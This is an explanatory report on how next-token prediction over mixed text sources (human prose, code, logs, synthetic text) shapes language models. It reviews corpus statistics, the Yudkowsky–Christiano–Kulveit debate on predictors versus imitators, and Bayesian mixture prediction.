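# How predicting every source of text shapes a language model's internal structure

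## What a language model is trained to predict, and what produced the text

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers run it over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that whatever came next in the text receives a higher probability. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are first trained this way. A single network has to predict text from novelists and forum users, as well as from compilers, translation software, measuring instruments and, increasingly, other language models. Researchers are still studying what internal structure this task produces, which depends largely on how the training score works and what the text contains.

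### Tokens and log loss

Before a model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and replaces each one with an integer. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this list of integers is a text model's only sensory input. The model receives even a table or a poem as a list of integers, without a picture of the page.

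In next-token prediction, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens that came before. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 entries. Training then penalises the model by the log loss:

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it probability 0.5, 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01, and less than 0.02 bits if it gave 0.99. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 16.6 bits on every token. Psycholinguists call the same quantity surprisal when they use it to predict how long people take to read a word, as in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026). The average loss over many tokens is the cross-entropy.

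Probabilities multiply along a passage, so logarithmic losses add, and the total is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole passage. The logarithm also makes the average loss lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose one of two words follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, and the other follows it the rest of the time. A model that gives the more common word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. The average loss rises to 1 bit if the model gives that word 0.5, and to 1.10 bits if it gives an overconfident 0.9.

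The training loss counts every token equally, whether it is part of a misspelling, a false claim or a checksum, and is higher when the model gave that token a low probability. It does not depend on whether the text is true or useful.

Tokenizers differ, so losses per token are hard to compare between models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, therefore uses bits per byte in its small-scale tests, dividing the total loss on an answer by the answer's length in bytes. Text reaches the model in windows of fixed length, which can start or end partway through a document. In a common arrangement described in *OPEN-1B* (2026), the training program draws documents at random from several collections, joins them with a separator token and slices the result every 4,096 tokens. A window can start in the middle of a physics paper and continue with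 a web page and then a Python file. Only the separator marks the change, and no label tells the model what kind of text follows.

### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives. In a transformer, each token's integer selects a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector starts that token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer normally has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. An attention head compares the current vector with those before it, weights them by how well they match, and adds a mixture of their information to the current position's stream. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

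If the opening of a document shows that it is a server log, that information can affect the next prediction only if attention carries it into the current position's residual stream. In most experiments on internal structure, researchers look for this information there.

Newer designs modify this plan. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which has 52 layers, only 6 of which use attention. Another 23 are Mamba layers, which pass a fixed-size running summary along the text, and the remaining 23 send each token through a few small specialist networks chosen from many. The training score is still log loss. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds a second loss, with a weight of 0.1, for predicting tokens further ahead.

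### What counts as a source

In this report, a source is whatever produced a stretch of text, whether a person, a program, a measuring device or another model. (Dataset tables use the word for a collection, such as "GitHub" or "Wikipedia".) One document can have several sources. On an ordinary news page, a reporter wrote the article, an editor cut it, a template produced the menu and readers wrote the comments. The boundary between sources is easy to see in a programming notebook, where the programmer types the code and the computer adds the output, which can be much longer. *Llemma* (2023), a paper on a mathematical language model, notes that many notebook files were large because they held long error traces and images encoded as text.

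The next token depends on different things in different sources of raw text. In edited prose, it depends on the writer's subject and habits, and in chat, on at least two people. Source code has to compile. A server or build log records the state of a machine, and a table may record measurements that no one composed. Base64 encodes the bytes of another file in an alphabet of 64 characters, so that file determines the string. A genetic sequence in a biology paper comes from an organism by way of a sequencing machine. A machine-translated page depends on the foreign original and the translation program, while an AI-written page depends on a model and someone's prompt. Layout can be mechanical even when people wrote the words, as in emails and court rulings wrapped to a fixed line width.

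### Shares in documented corpora

For several years the standard open corpus was The Pile, which Gao and colleagues released in 2020. It still matters because the Pythia models, a family of small transformers that researchers often study, learned from its roughly 300 billion tokens. Current corpora are 20 to 90 times larger. Olmo 3's main training mix is one of the best documented:

| Collection in the Olmo 3 mix | Tokens | Share |
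|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, typically dominates the training mix. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that general web text makes up 79.8% of the mix for SmolLM3 and 92.6% for Marin, two other open models.

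Developers choose these shares. The Olmo team had only 137 billion tokens of code and used them about three times. To set the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, fitted a formula to the results, and chose the mix with the lowest predicted average loss on a set of test answers. The amount of code or mathematics a model is trained on therefore doesn't show how common either is in the world.

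The categories also give little information about sources in the narrower sense. Neither Olmo 3 nor Soofi S has a separate category for logs, tables or genetic sequences, which are scattered through web pages, papers and code. Conversation is only slightly easier to find. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists Reddit data within a mixed category, which makes up 2.9% of the first-phase mix according to Droste and colleagues.

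Developers do count text that models have written or rewritten for training, and some corpora contain a lot of it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two categories of synthetic text generated from filtered web documents. Soofi S reuses NVIDIA's collections, and Droste and colleagues give the share of each. In the first and longest phase of training, synthetic web text (rephrased pages, question-and-answer versions, translations into English) supplies 30% of the tokens. Model-made reviews, dialogues and rewrites of real programs supply another 5%, about a third of all the code. Exercise-style data for instruction, mathematics and science, much of it also synthetic, supplies nearly 14%. Machine-translated and synthetic German adds a little over 1%. In total, a language model or translation program may be the immediate source of close to half the tokens in this phase. The Olmo team, by contrast,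 kept its main mix to what it calls natural data and saved question-answer and chat material for later.

"Natural" web data also contains AI text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by measuring how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text on the web. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with a usable amount of text contained passages that a language model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 33% on English-only pages and 17% on pages with no English. On .com sites it was 29.5%, and on .gov and .edu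 sites about 6%.

That figure covers every page in a snapshot, including old ones, so the share among newly published pages is probably higher. That share may have stopped rising, at least for English articles. Visokay and colleagues cite counts by the firm Graphite in which the share among new articles rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Neither measure translates directly into a share of training tokens, because a page with one AI-edited paragraph counts the same as a page written entirely by AI, and developers discard most pages.

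### What filtering removes

Language models learn from a filtered selection of text, rather than from "all text" or "the whole internet", as people sometimes say. Olmo 3's web pipeline, for example, started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Rules about length, spam phrases, excess symbols, internal repetition and language (English only) left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A further pass removed 14% of the remaining bytes by deleting long strings that recurred across the collection, mostly headers, footers and other boilerplate. The final mix draws on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start.

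Several of these rules remove machine output more often than other text, because logs are repetitive and data files are mostly digits and symbols. The Olmo team dropped any academic PDF that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Olmo's code comes from a GitHub collection with even stricter rules. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes filters that remove files with more than 100,000 lines, remove files labeled as auto-generated, and search for long runs of Base64 or hexadecimal data. The same filters keep plain-text files only if they have names such as "readme", "notes" or "requirements", so a build log saved as build.txt would be removed.

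More recent pipelines tend to repair files where they can. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first rewrite Base64 passages, licence notices and passwords, then test what is left for generated code, compressed scripts and too many digits. Their initial screening kept about 7.8 billion files, and cleaning and removing near-copies reduced that to 3.98 billion.

Some machine output survives all this, often because a person has quoted it. The largest code collection in Soofi S's first phase comes from web pages, and its makers deliberately kept the tutorials, blog posts and question threads around each piece of code. Such threads often contain error messages and short log excerpts. The logs in this training data are mostly fragments with a human explanation nearby, and seldom the gigabytes of unbroken output that servers produce.

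### Base models and post-training

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Olmo 3's base model was trained in three stages: 5.9 trillion tokens of the main data mix, then 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code, questions and instructions, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good example answers. It continued with training on pairs of better and worse answers and ended with reinforcement learning.

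In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a checking program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model generates the tokens itself, so there is no existing text to predict. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way on reasoning, coding, safety and chat tasks. NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models, which then guided the main model token by token on text the main model had written.

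The most capable commercial models are trained on a similarly mixed set of sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include web crawls, code, licensed data, physical texts, chats from users who allow it, synthetic text and material from reinforcement learning, but the summary doesn't give the share of each. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also lists internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

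Predicting text that was not written for training is one stage in making a current model, and even a base model may have learned from a good deal of text that other models generated for training. Training Olmo 3's base model still used more than 90% of the computation. Anthropic's summary contains no comparable figure for Claude.

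## The argument that predicting a source differs from being one

A language model's log loss depends on how well it predicts whatever produced a page, and predicting a source can be much harder than doing what the source did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short and much-debated essay on how GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is trained by next-token prediction. He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers. One commenter had heard this view from engineers at Google.

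The essay makes three claims, with very uneven support:

- A model can go on lowering its loss by gaining skills that no author of the text had.
- Predicting text is a different task from being a human, and a harder one.
- A model trained on that task will therefore probably not think the way humans do.

### Yudkowsky's examples

Yudkowsky first imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them. A model receives the product first, so it can predict the primes only by factoring the product. Yudkowsky says GPT won't manage this for large primes, but he uses the example to show that a predictor may need abilities the source never used.

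A list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, is also easier to write than to predict. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string. Computing the string takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Anyone with a standard program can write such a list, but a model would have to break the function to predict each plaintext from its hash.

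More ordinary text can have the same asymmetry. Scientists run an experiment and write down the results, but a model has to predict the results section from the introduction and methods. A reporter writes up the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen the day before. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever, but a model that reliably predicts the fever needs something like a theory of the disease.

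Yudkowsky also points out that training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An observer who can tell which mistake a person is about to make knows something that the person doesn't. An actress who used this knowledge to play the person would make the same mistakes on cue, and the audience would learn little about how error-prone she was herself.

Yudkowsky also notes that people may spend hours or days on a passage, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which he estimates at about 200 steps.

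In the last example, a person who is asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no skill, since any words will do. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps also reads everything the speaker has posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability of coming next. Its loss on that word would be only 2.3 bits. Such a mind could imitate the speaker very well and would be far more capable. Yudkowsky adds that GPTs are not at this level.

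The idea behind all these examples, which Yudkowsky credits to OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, is that a model learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever used the word "projection" rather than "shadow" in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, just after GPT-4's release. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* quotes him saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". According to a fuller transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), his reason was that a network can compress the statistical patterns in text very well only by representing what produced them.

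The shadow metaphor also implies a limit, because differently shaped objects can cast the same shadow. A model could be wrong about any feature of a source that doesn't affect the text, and the error would not raise its loss.

### What a model can learn from hashes and primes

The hash example is the clearest of the set, but the least relevant to what training produces. SHA-256, a common hash function, outputs 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If the hash comes first and the plaintext is too long to guess, a model that can't break the function does best by giving each of the 16 possible characters a probability of 1/16. Its loss is then 4 bits per character, or 256 bits for the whole hash. Its loss on the plaintext that follows is the same as it would be without the hash.

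When a hash comes before its plaintext, the pair adds the same constant to the loss of every model that has learned what a hash looks like, whatever else the model has learned. No small change to the parameters can lower this constant, so the model learns nothing about reversing hashes, however many pairs it is trained on. It can still memorise a pair that recurs often, such as the word "password" and its hash. If the plaintext comes first, predicting the hash takes only the computation that the source performed.

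The prime factors of a number are slightly easier to predict than the plaintext behind a hash. A model can learn to factor small numbers, and once the first of two primes appears in the text, it can get the second by division. When the primes are large, predicting the first is as hopeless as predicting the plaintext. AI agents helped factor an 896-bit RSA number (a product of two large primes) in September 2026 by adapting existing factoring software and running it on idle machines, not by predicting digits, according to "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

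Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Yudkowsky that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly reveals little about a system that does it imperfectly. He describes a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time. Christiano thought the same point applied to GPT-4, because its loss was nowhere near the best possible.

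Jan Kulveit, also an AI safety researcher, posted a longer reply along the same lines. He writes that evolution and upbringing lead some people to try to predict lottery numbers, but an observer can't infer much about those people from the difficulty of the task. Later in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he offers his readers a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The offer gives them a very hard task and a large reward but doesn't make them any smarter.

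Despite Kulveit's objection, the hash and prime examples still support Yudkowsky's conclusion that predicting a source's text can require abilities the source lacks. But showing that training might actually make a model more capable than its sources would require examples of text where a small gain in skill slightly lowers the loss.

### Skill beyond the authors'

Results sections and case histories report outcomes that can be hard to predict. Suppose a drug trial could go either way. A model that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit on the statement of the outcome, while a model that gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits. A slightly better grasp of pharmacology makes forecasts slightly better on average, so training can produce that improvement. The loss keeps falling as the forecasts improve, even after they become better than the authors'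 own would have been. Kulveit and Christiano both accept this.

It is harder to say how strongly training pushes in that direction. If the model's total loss on the paper is 20,000 bits, a better guess about the outcome reduces it by less than one bit. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in predicting wording, format and subject vocabulary. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model wants to know whether it produces "Kenya", but the loss gives "rainy" and "capital" the same weight. The commenter concluded that tests designed around human interests underestimate models. Some of the loss on a trial's outcome also comes from chance, or from facts about the patients that the paper leaves out, and medical knowledge can't remove that part.

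What prediction requires also depends on the source of the text. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a physics professor who considers a student's question in silence and then answers it. To predict a new answer accurately, a model would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor does. This example supports the argument that a model must match its source, but the argument that it must exceed its source is strongest when the author recorded something they did not determine, such as a patient's temperature or an election result.

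Two commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether a model trained to predict chess games could play better than the human players it learned from. One, titotal, imagines a very advanced GPT trained on every human chess game and no computer games. It would become superb at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves but would still lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games name the winner first, a user could get superhuman moves by starting with "This is a game which white wins".

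Shlomi is right about the order of text, but the conclusion about chess doesn't follow. For a perfect predictor of human games:

probability of a move, given that White wins = usual probability of the move × White's chance of winning after it ÷ White's chance of winning before it

If White wins half the games that reach a certain position, knowing that White won can at most double the probability of any move. A brilliant move that humans play there once in a thousand games would appear in at most one in five hundred of the games White won, so the model would play like the humans who won. But to get these probabilities right, it would have to judge positions very accurately, perhaps better than the players could. Its knowledge of chess could then exceed the skill its moves show, which is Yudkowsky's point about the actress.

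In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever suggests a different way for a model to exceed human ability. If the model is good enough, we could ask it what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He says the model would get that insight from the data of ordinary people, because a model that has learned how thoughts, feelings and ideas produce behaviour could extrapolate to someone with greater mental ability. This may be true, but log loss doesn't directly support it. The training text contains nothing written by the imaginary person, so no training step checks the extrapolation.

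This argument concerns prediction alone. One review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong called the question academic by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and reinforcement learning from human ratings. The book's website likewise says that current models no longer purely predict. For example, ChatGPT could predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, but would often give another punchline because of its later training. The essay is therefore dated as an argument about the limits of finished products, but it is still relevant to what a base model learns.

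### Whether the task is harder than being a human

Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. Most of the objections are to this sentence.

Kulveit replies that people also face a prediction task that no level of skill completes. According to a widely held theory in neuroscience, a brain learns partly by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle. The friend's brain needed a predictive model of what a complicated set of detectors and computers would output after a vast number of particle collisions. Kulveit says that, with unlimited resources, predicting one's sensory input is about as hard as predicting the internet.

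Yudkowsky's sentence therefore seems to compare a near-perfect score at one task with an ordinary score at another. In the later discussion, Kulveit tries to fix the comparison by setting a standard for each task, but finds that neither is clearly harder. People would fail to predict text at GPT-4's level, and GPT-4 would fail to do what a human brain does at a human level. Failing at a task also doesn't show that a mind is weaker overall, since people can't store a random 50,000-digit number but a phone can.

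Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He agreed that the broader comparison would be false, and said he had been responding only to the idea that imitating people can't produce abilities people lack. Another commenter read the disputed sentence to mean that predicting text is harder than predicting it only as well as a human can, and noted that the same is true of nearly every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that reading.

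On that reading the sentence is true, but it adds nothing to the claim that the loss has no ceiling at human level. The LessWrong reviewer mentioned above accuses the essay of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The reviewer says the title and last line present GPTs as predictors rather than imitators or simulators, while the argument shows only that they are trained to predict. The reviewer adds that if the aim is to show that models think differently from people, it matters whether their tasks differ but hardly matters which task is harder.

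A person predicts the input to one body, while a language model predicts the writing of millions of people and machines. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) compares language models with active inference, a theory in which an organism predicts its sensory input and acts on the world to make that input match its predictions. Kulveit argues that the models mostly fit the theory but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results.

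The blogger Scott Alexander puts more weight on the similarity. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he describes the brain as predicting the next piece of sense data, which he considers closely but not exactly analogous to next-token prediction. One participant in the earlier discussion had already objected to this kind of comparison, arguing that the tasks people and models were actually solving in 2023 didn't look alike, even if perfect predictors of text and of sensation might. The participant added that training could alter a network far more than experience can alter a brain.

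### The simulator view

Yudkowsky ends his essay by saying that GPTs are not "Simulators", the title of a September 2022 essay by a researcher who writes as Janus. At the time, people who wrote about AI safety mostly thought in terms of agents that pursue goals or oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that a base model has learned a rule for how text tends to continue, and is neither an agent nor an oracle. When a program repeatedly picks a token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, the rule generates a process that unfolds over time, such as a conversation or a story with several characters.

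Janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters, or "simulacra", to the things that move according to those laws. A character in the text can have goals and beliefs that the model itself lacks, just as an animal can have the goal of finding food although the laws of physics have no goals. On this view, tests of a model often measure whichever character the prompt produces.

The two essays have more in common than Yudkowsky's last line suggests. Janus also denies that the most capable author limits how capable a model can be, and says that something able to predict every author is more formidable than any one of them. Several readers thought the remaining dispute was mostly about words. The network on its own gives probabilities, which makes it a predictor, and running it in a loop that picks tokens produces simulations. Janus made much the same point in reply to Yudkowsky,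 saying that predictors with a sampling loop are simulators.

Another participant in that thread used the hash example to show that predicting a source still differs from being one. A program whose only job is to produce realistic pairs of hash and plaintext, hash first, could make perfect pairs by secretly picking a phrase, computing its hash, and writing the hash before the phrase. Yudkowsky has a similar contrast in mind when he mentions GANs, an older design in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones.

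Next-token training discourages a model from secretly choosing a phrase before predicting its hash. Suppose a model does choose one and gives the first character of its hash a probability of 0.9, dividing the rest evenly among the other 15 characters. The real text will nearly always contain a different hash, so the model's average loss on that character is about 6.8 bits, compared with 4 bits if it had given all 16 characters equal probability. Training therefore favours equal probabilities, and the resulting model generates a random string that looks like a hash, followed by an unrelated phrase.

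A good predictor can be a poor simulator when a source makes a hidden choice and the text reveals it only in scrambled form. It is unclear how common this is outside cryptography. In most writing, the text reveals hidden choices gradually, and a model can track several possibilities until the text narrows them down.

### Whether a model thinks like its sources

Yudkowsky's argument that models won't think like people rests largely on the difficulty of the task, which is a weak basis if the claim about difficulty is only that there is no ceiling. He also has a more specific argument. Working out exactly who is speaking, in enough detail to predict the word "mongo", seems to him much harder than saying it. He therefore doubts that a model consists mainly of a powerful ability to be any human, plus a weaker part that picks the right one. He says that predicting how a flint handaxe will chip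 isn't mostly a matter of behaving like a handaxe.

Kulveit thinks the example misleads, because a mind that could predict "mongo" is so far from feasible that intuitions about it are worthless. A predictor with limited resources would use almost none of them on strings that follow a phrase like "here are some random words". It would use them where prediction takes few resources, and Kulveit suggests that the method that takes few is sometimes the one humans use. He divides mistakes into random ones, which a model can't predict, and systematic ones, which it can often predict most simply by reproducing the process that led to them.

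Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that models probably think very differently from humans, and that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" is a bad description. But he distinguishes two ways a model could develop its most useful thinking. It might reason about the world to predict what a person will say, or it might reach good answers by predicting what a person would say, having copied steps of human reasoning that work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

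Christiano suggests comparing a model's direct predictions of how a news story will turn out with the forecasts it produces by predicting a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copied human reasoning. In 2023, Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. A model near the limit of prediction would gain little from the copied steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before reaching that limit. Kulveit also expected a mixture.

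Sutskever's view is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's, although Yudkowsky borrows Sutskever's metaphor. In the talk *Inside OpenAI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), Sutskever says that a large network that guesses the next word really well may be "not that different from what people do when they speak". His claim depends on the assumption that artificial neurons are not so different from biological ones, so the training task alone wouldn't be enough.

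Alexander argues that we can infer little about a system's thoughts from its training task. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. He expects people and models to be similar at the level of ordinary reasoning, where both carry the one, and strange at the level of neurons or vectors, where both use odd geometrical tricks. If he is right, whether a model thinks like a human depends on the level of description, and we can't determine the answer at any level from the loss or the difficulty of the task.

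Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and writes that 27 + 35 = 52. After reading a page of the pupil's homework, a model could predict the next wrong answer by adding each column and dropping the carry, as the pupil does. It could also work out the correct sum, 62, and then subtract ten, like Yudkowsky's actress making a mistake on cue. Both methods give the same prediction and the same loss, so researchers would have to look inside the model to find out which one it had learned.

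## What an ideal predictor of mixed sources has to keep track of

A model can predict the pupil's next wrong sum only after earlier answers have shown that this pupil doesn't carry. If a different pupil is answering the same question, the best prediction may be the correct sum. So however a model does the arithmetic, its prediction has to depend on who is probably writing. Probability theory describes this dependence exactly for an ideal predictor, meaning one with the lowest average log loss possible without a label naming the source.

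### The mixture rule

Suppose that each document in a corpus comes from one of several sources, and that each source has its own probabilities for what it writes. The probability of a stretch of text is then a sum:

P(text) = sum over sources of P(source) × P(text | source)

The vertical bar means "given". P(source), the prior, is the share of documents that come from that source. To get the probability of a next token, divide the probability of the text with that token added by the probability of the text without it. The result is the mixture rule:

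P(next token | text) = sum over sources of P(source | text) × P(next token | text, source)

An ideal predictor's output is therefore an average of specialists' predictions, one specialist for each source. The weight on each specialist is the probability that its source wrote the text so far, which comes from Bayes' rule:

P(source | text) = P(source) × P(text | source) ÷ P(text)

Take a corpus with only two sources, prose and a logging program, and assume for simplicity that tokens are independent once the source is fixed.

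| | Prose | Logging program |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "ERROR" | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a digit | 0.02 | 0.6 |

At the start of a document, the probability of a digit is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078. Suppose the first token is "ERROR". The probability that a document is prose and starts this way is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the probability that it is a log and starts this way is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The probability that this document is a log therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.005 ÷ 0.0059 = 0.85, and the probability that the next token is a digit rises to 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51.

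The example treats tokens within each source as independent, so "ERROR" raises the probability of a digit from 0.078 to 0.51 only by making it more likely that the source is a log. The probability that the source is a log then rises to 0.994 if the next token is a digit and drops to 0.69 if it is anything else.

Real tokens depend on the text before them. A digit is much more likely in the middle of a timestamp than after a comma in a sentence. The mixture rule still holds, because each specialist's prediction can depend on all the earlier text, but the arithmetic is harder.

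Some sources are easier to tell apart than others. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow et al., 2025) uses a toy corpus in which one source mentions Mr. Dursley and another mentions Mr. Wonka, so a single surname identifies the source. Two sources may also share a vocabulary but allow different sequences, or differ only in how often they use each sequence. In the last case, the evidence builds up gradually and never quite reaches certainty. Over a long document, a predictor can narrow down the language first, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude.

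### Why log loss rewards inferring the source

No training target names the source of a document, but the loss depends on how well a model infers it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the standard proof. Call the true distribution of the mixed text ξ and the model's distribution π. Then:

average loss of π − average loss of ξ = D(ξ ‖ π) ≥ 0

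D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The mixture rule gives exactly the probabilities in ξ, so a predictor that departs from the rule has a higher average loss.

We can measure this penalty in the two-source corpus. A model that had learned how common digits are overall but ignored context would still give a digit a probability of 0.078 after "ERROR", and its average loss on whether a digit comes next would be 1.94 bits, compared with 1.00 bit for the ideal predictor. Over a log of 1,000 tokens, its total loss on this yes-or-no question alone would be about 1,280 bits higher than a log specialist's.

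The ideal predictor's total loss exceeds the log specialist's by at most −log₂(0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits, however long the document is. This is because logs have a prior of 0.1, so the ideal predictor gives any text at least a tenth of the probability that the log specialist gives it. If a predictor ignores the source, its excess loss grows with every line.

A predictor can be ideal on average without being ideal on every source. Riechers and colleagues study sources that are biased coins. Suppose that three equally common coins land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and that the next document comes from the fair one. The predictor starts at 0.5 for heads, with a loss of 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, it gives more weight to the 75% coin and its prediction rises to 0.58, so the average loss on the second flip rises to 1.02 bits. Further flips eventually correct the mistake. The loss on fair coins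 thus depends on which other coins are in the corpus. With a very large number of different coins, the excess loss averaged over all of them falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n flips.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the general argument that training on many tasks teaches a neural network with memory to carry out inference through its changing internal activity, while its parameters stay fixed. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that memory is necessary. A model whose prediction at each position ignores the earlier tokens cannot in general match the mixture, even with unlimited capacity, because the weights on the sources depend on those tokens.

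In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave an early account of it as inference about a document's hidden theme. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the model had learned during training that documents have such themes, one being short biographies in which a nationality follows a name. The examples in the prompt make that theme more probable, and under that theme the next word is likely to be Curie's nationality.

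However, a prompt of this kind is unusual text. A biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, and seldom jumps to another person's name. Xie and colleagues therefore had to prove that the predictor can infer the theme despite this mismatch. In their setting, it can if each example provides more evidence about the theme than the awkward joins between examples take away. The predictor's error rate then falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the theme of the prompt was among those in training.

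### Sources that switch partway

The examples so far give each document one source, but a document can switch sources, as when a blog post includes ten lines of a pasted log. Genewein, Délétang and colleagues study this problem with strings of 0s and 1s whose statistics change abruptly at unmarked points. An ideal predictor has to weigh hypotheses about where the changes happened as well as what the source is now. The number of ways to divide a sequence grows exponentially with its length, although efficient algorithms can sum over all of them for some simple kinds of source.

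A predictor should be less certain of its conclusions if the source can switch. If it couldn't, a thousand tokens of ordinary prose would push the probability of the log hypothesis so close to zero that "ERROR" would make no difference. Suppose instead that the source has a 1% chance of switching after each token. The probability of the log hypothesis then never falls below 1%, and "ERROR" raises it from there to 34%. After the separator token between documents, an ideal predictor should return all the way to the prior, because the next document is a random draw.

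If the source can change partway through a text, its identity is another hidden fact the predictor has to track. The same mathematics applies to hidden facts that change within a single source, such as whether a server is starting up or shutting down, or whether a writer is still describing an opponent's view.

### Hidden states and belief updating

A hidden Markov model is a simple mathematical description of such a source. At each step, the source is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. It produces a token and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A predictor has access only to the tokens, so at best it can track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far.

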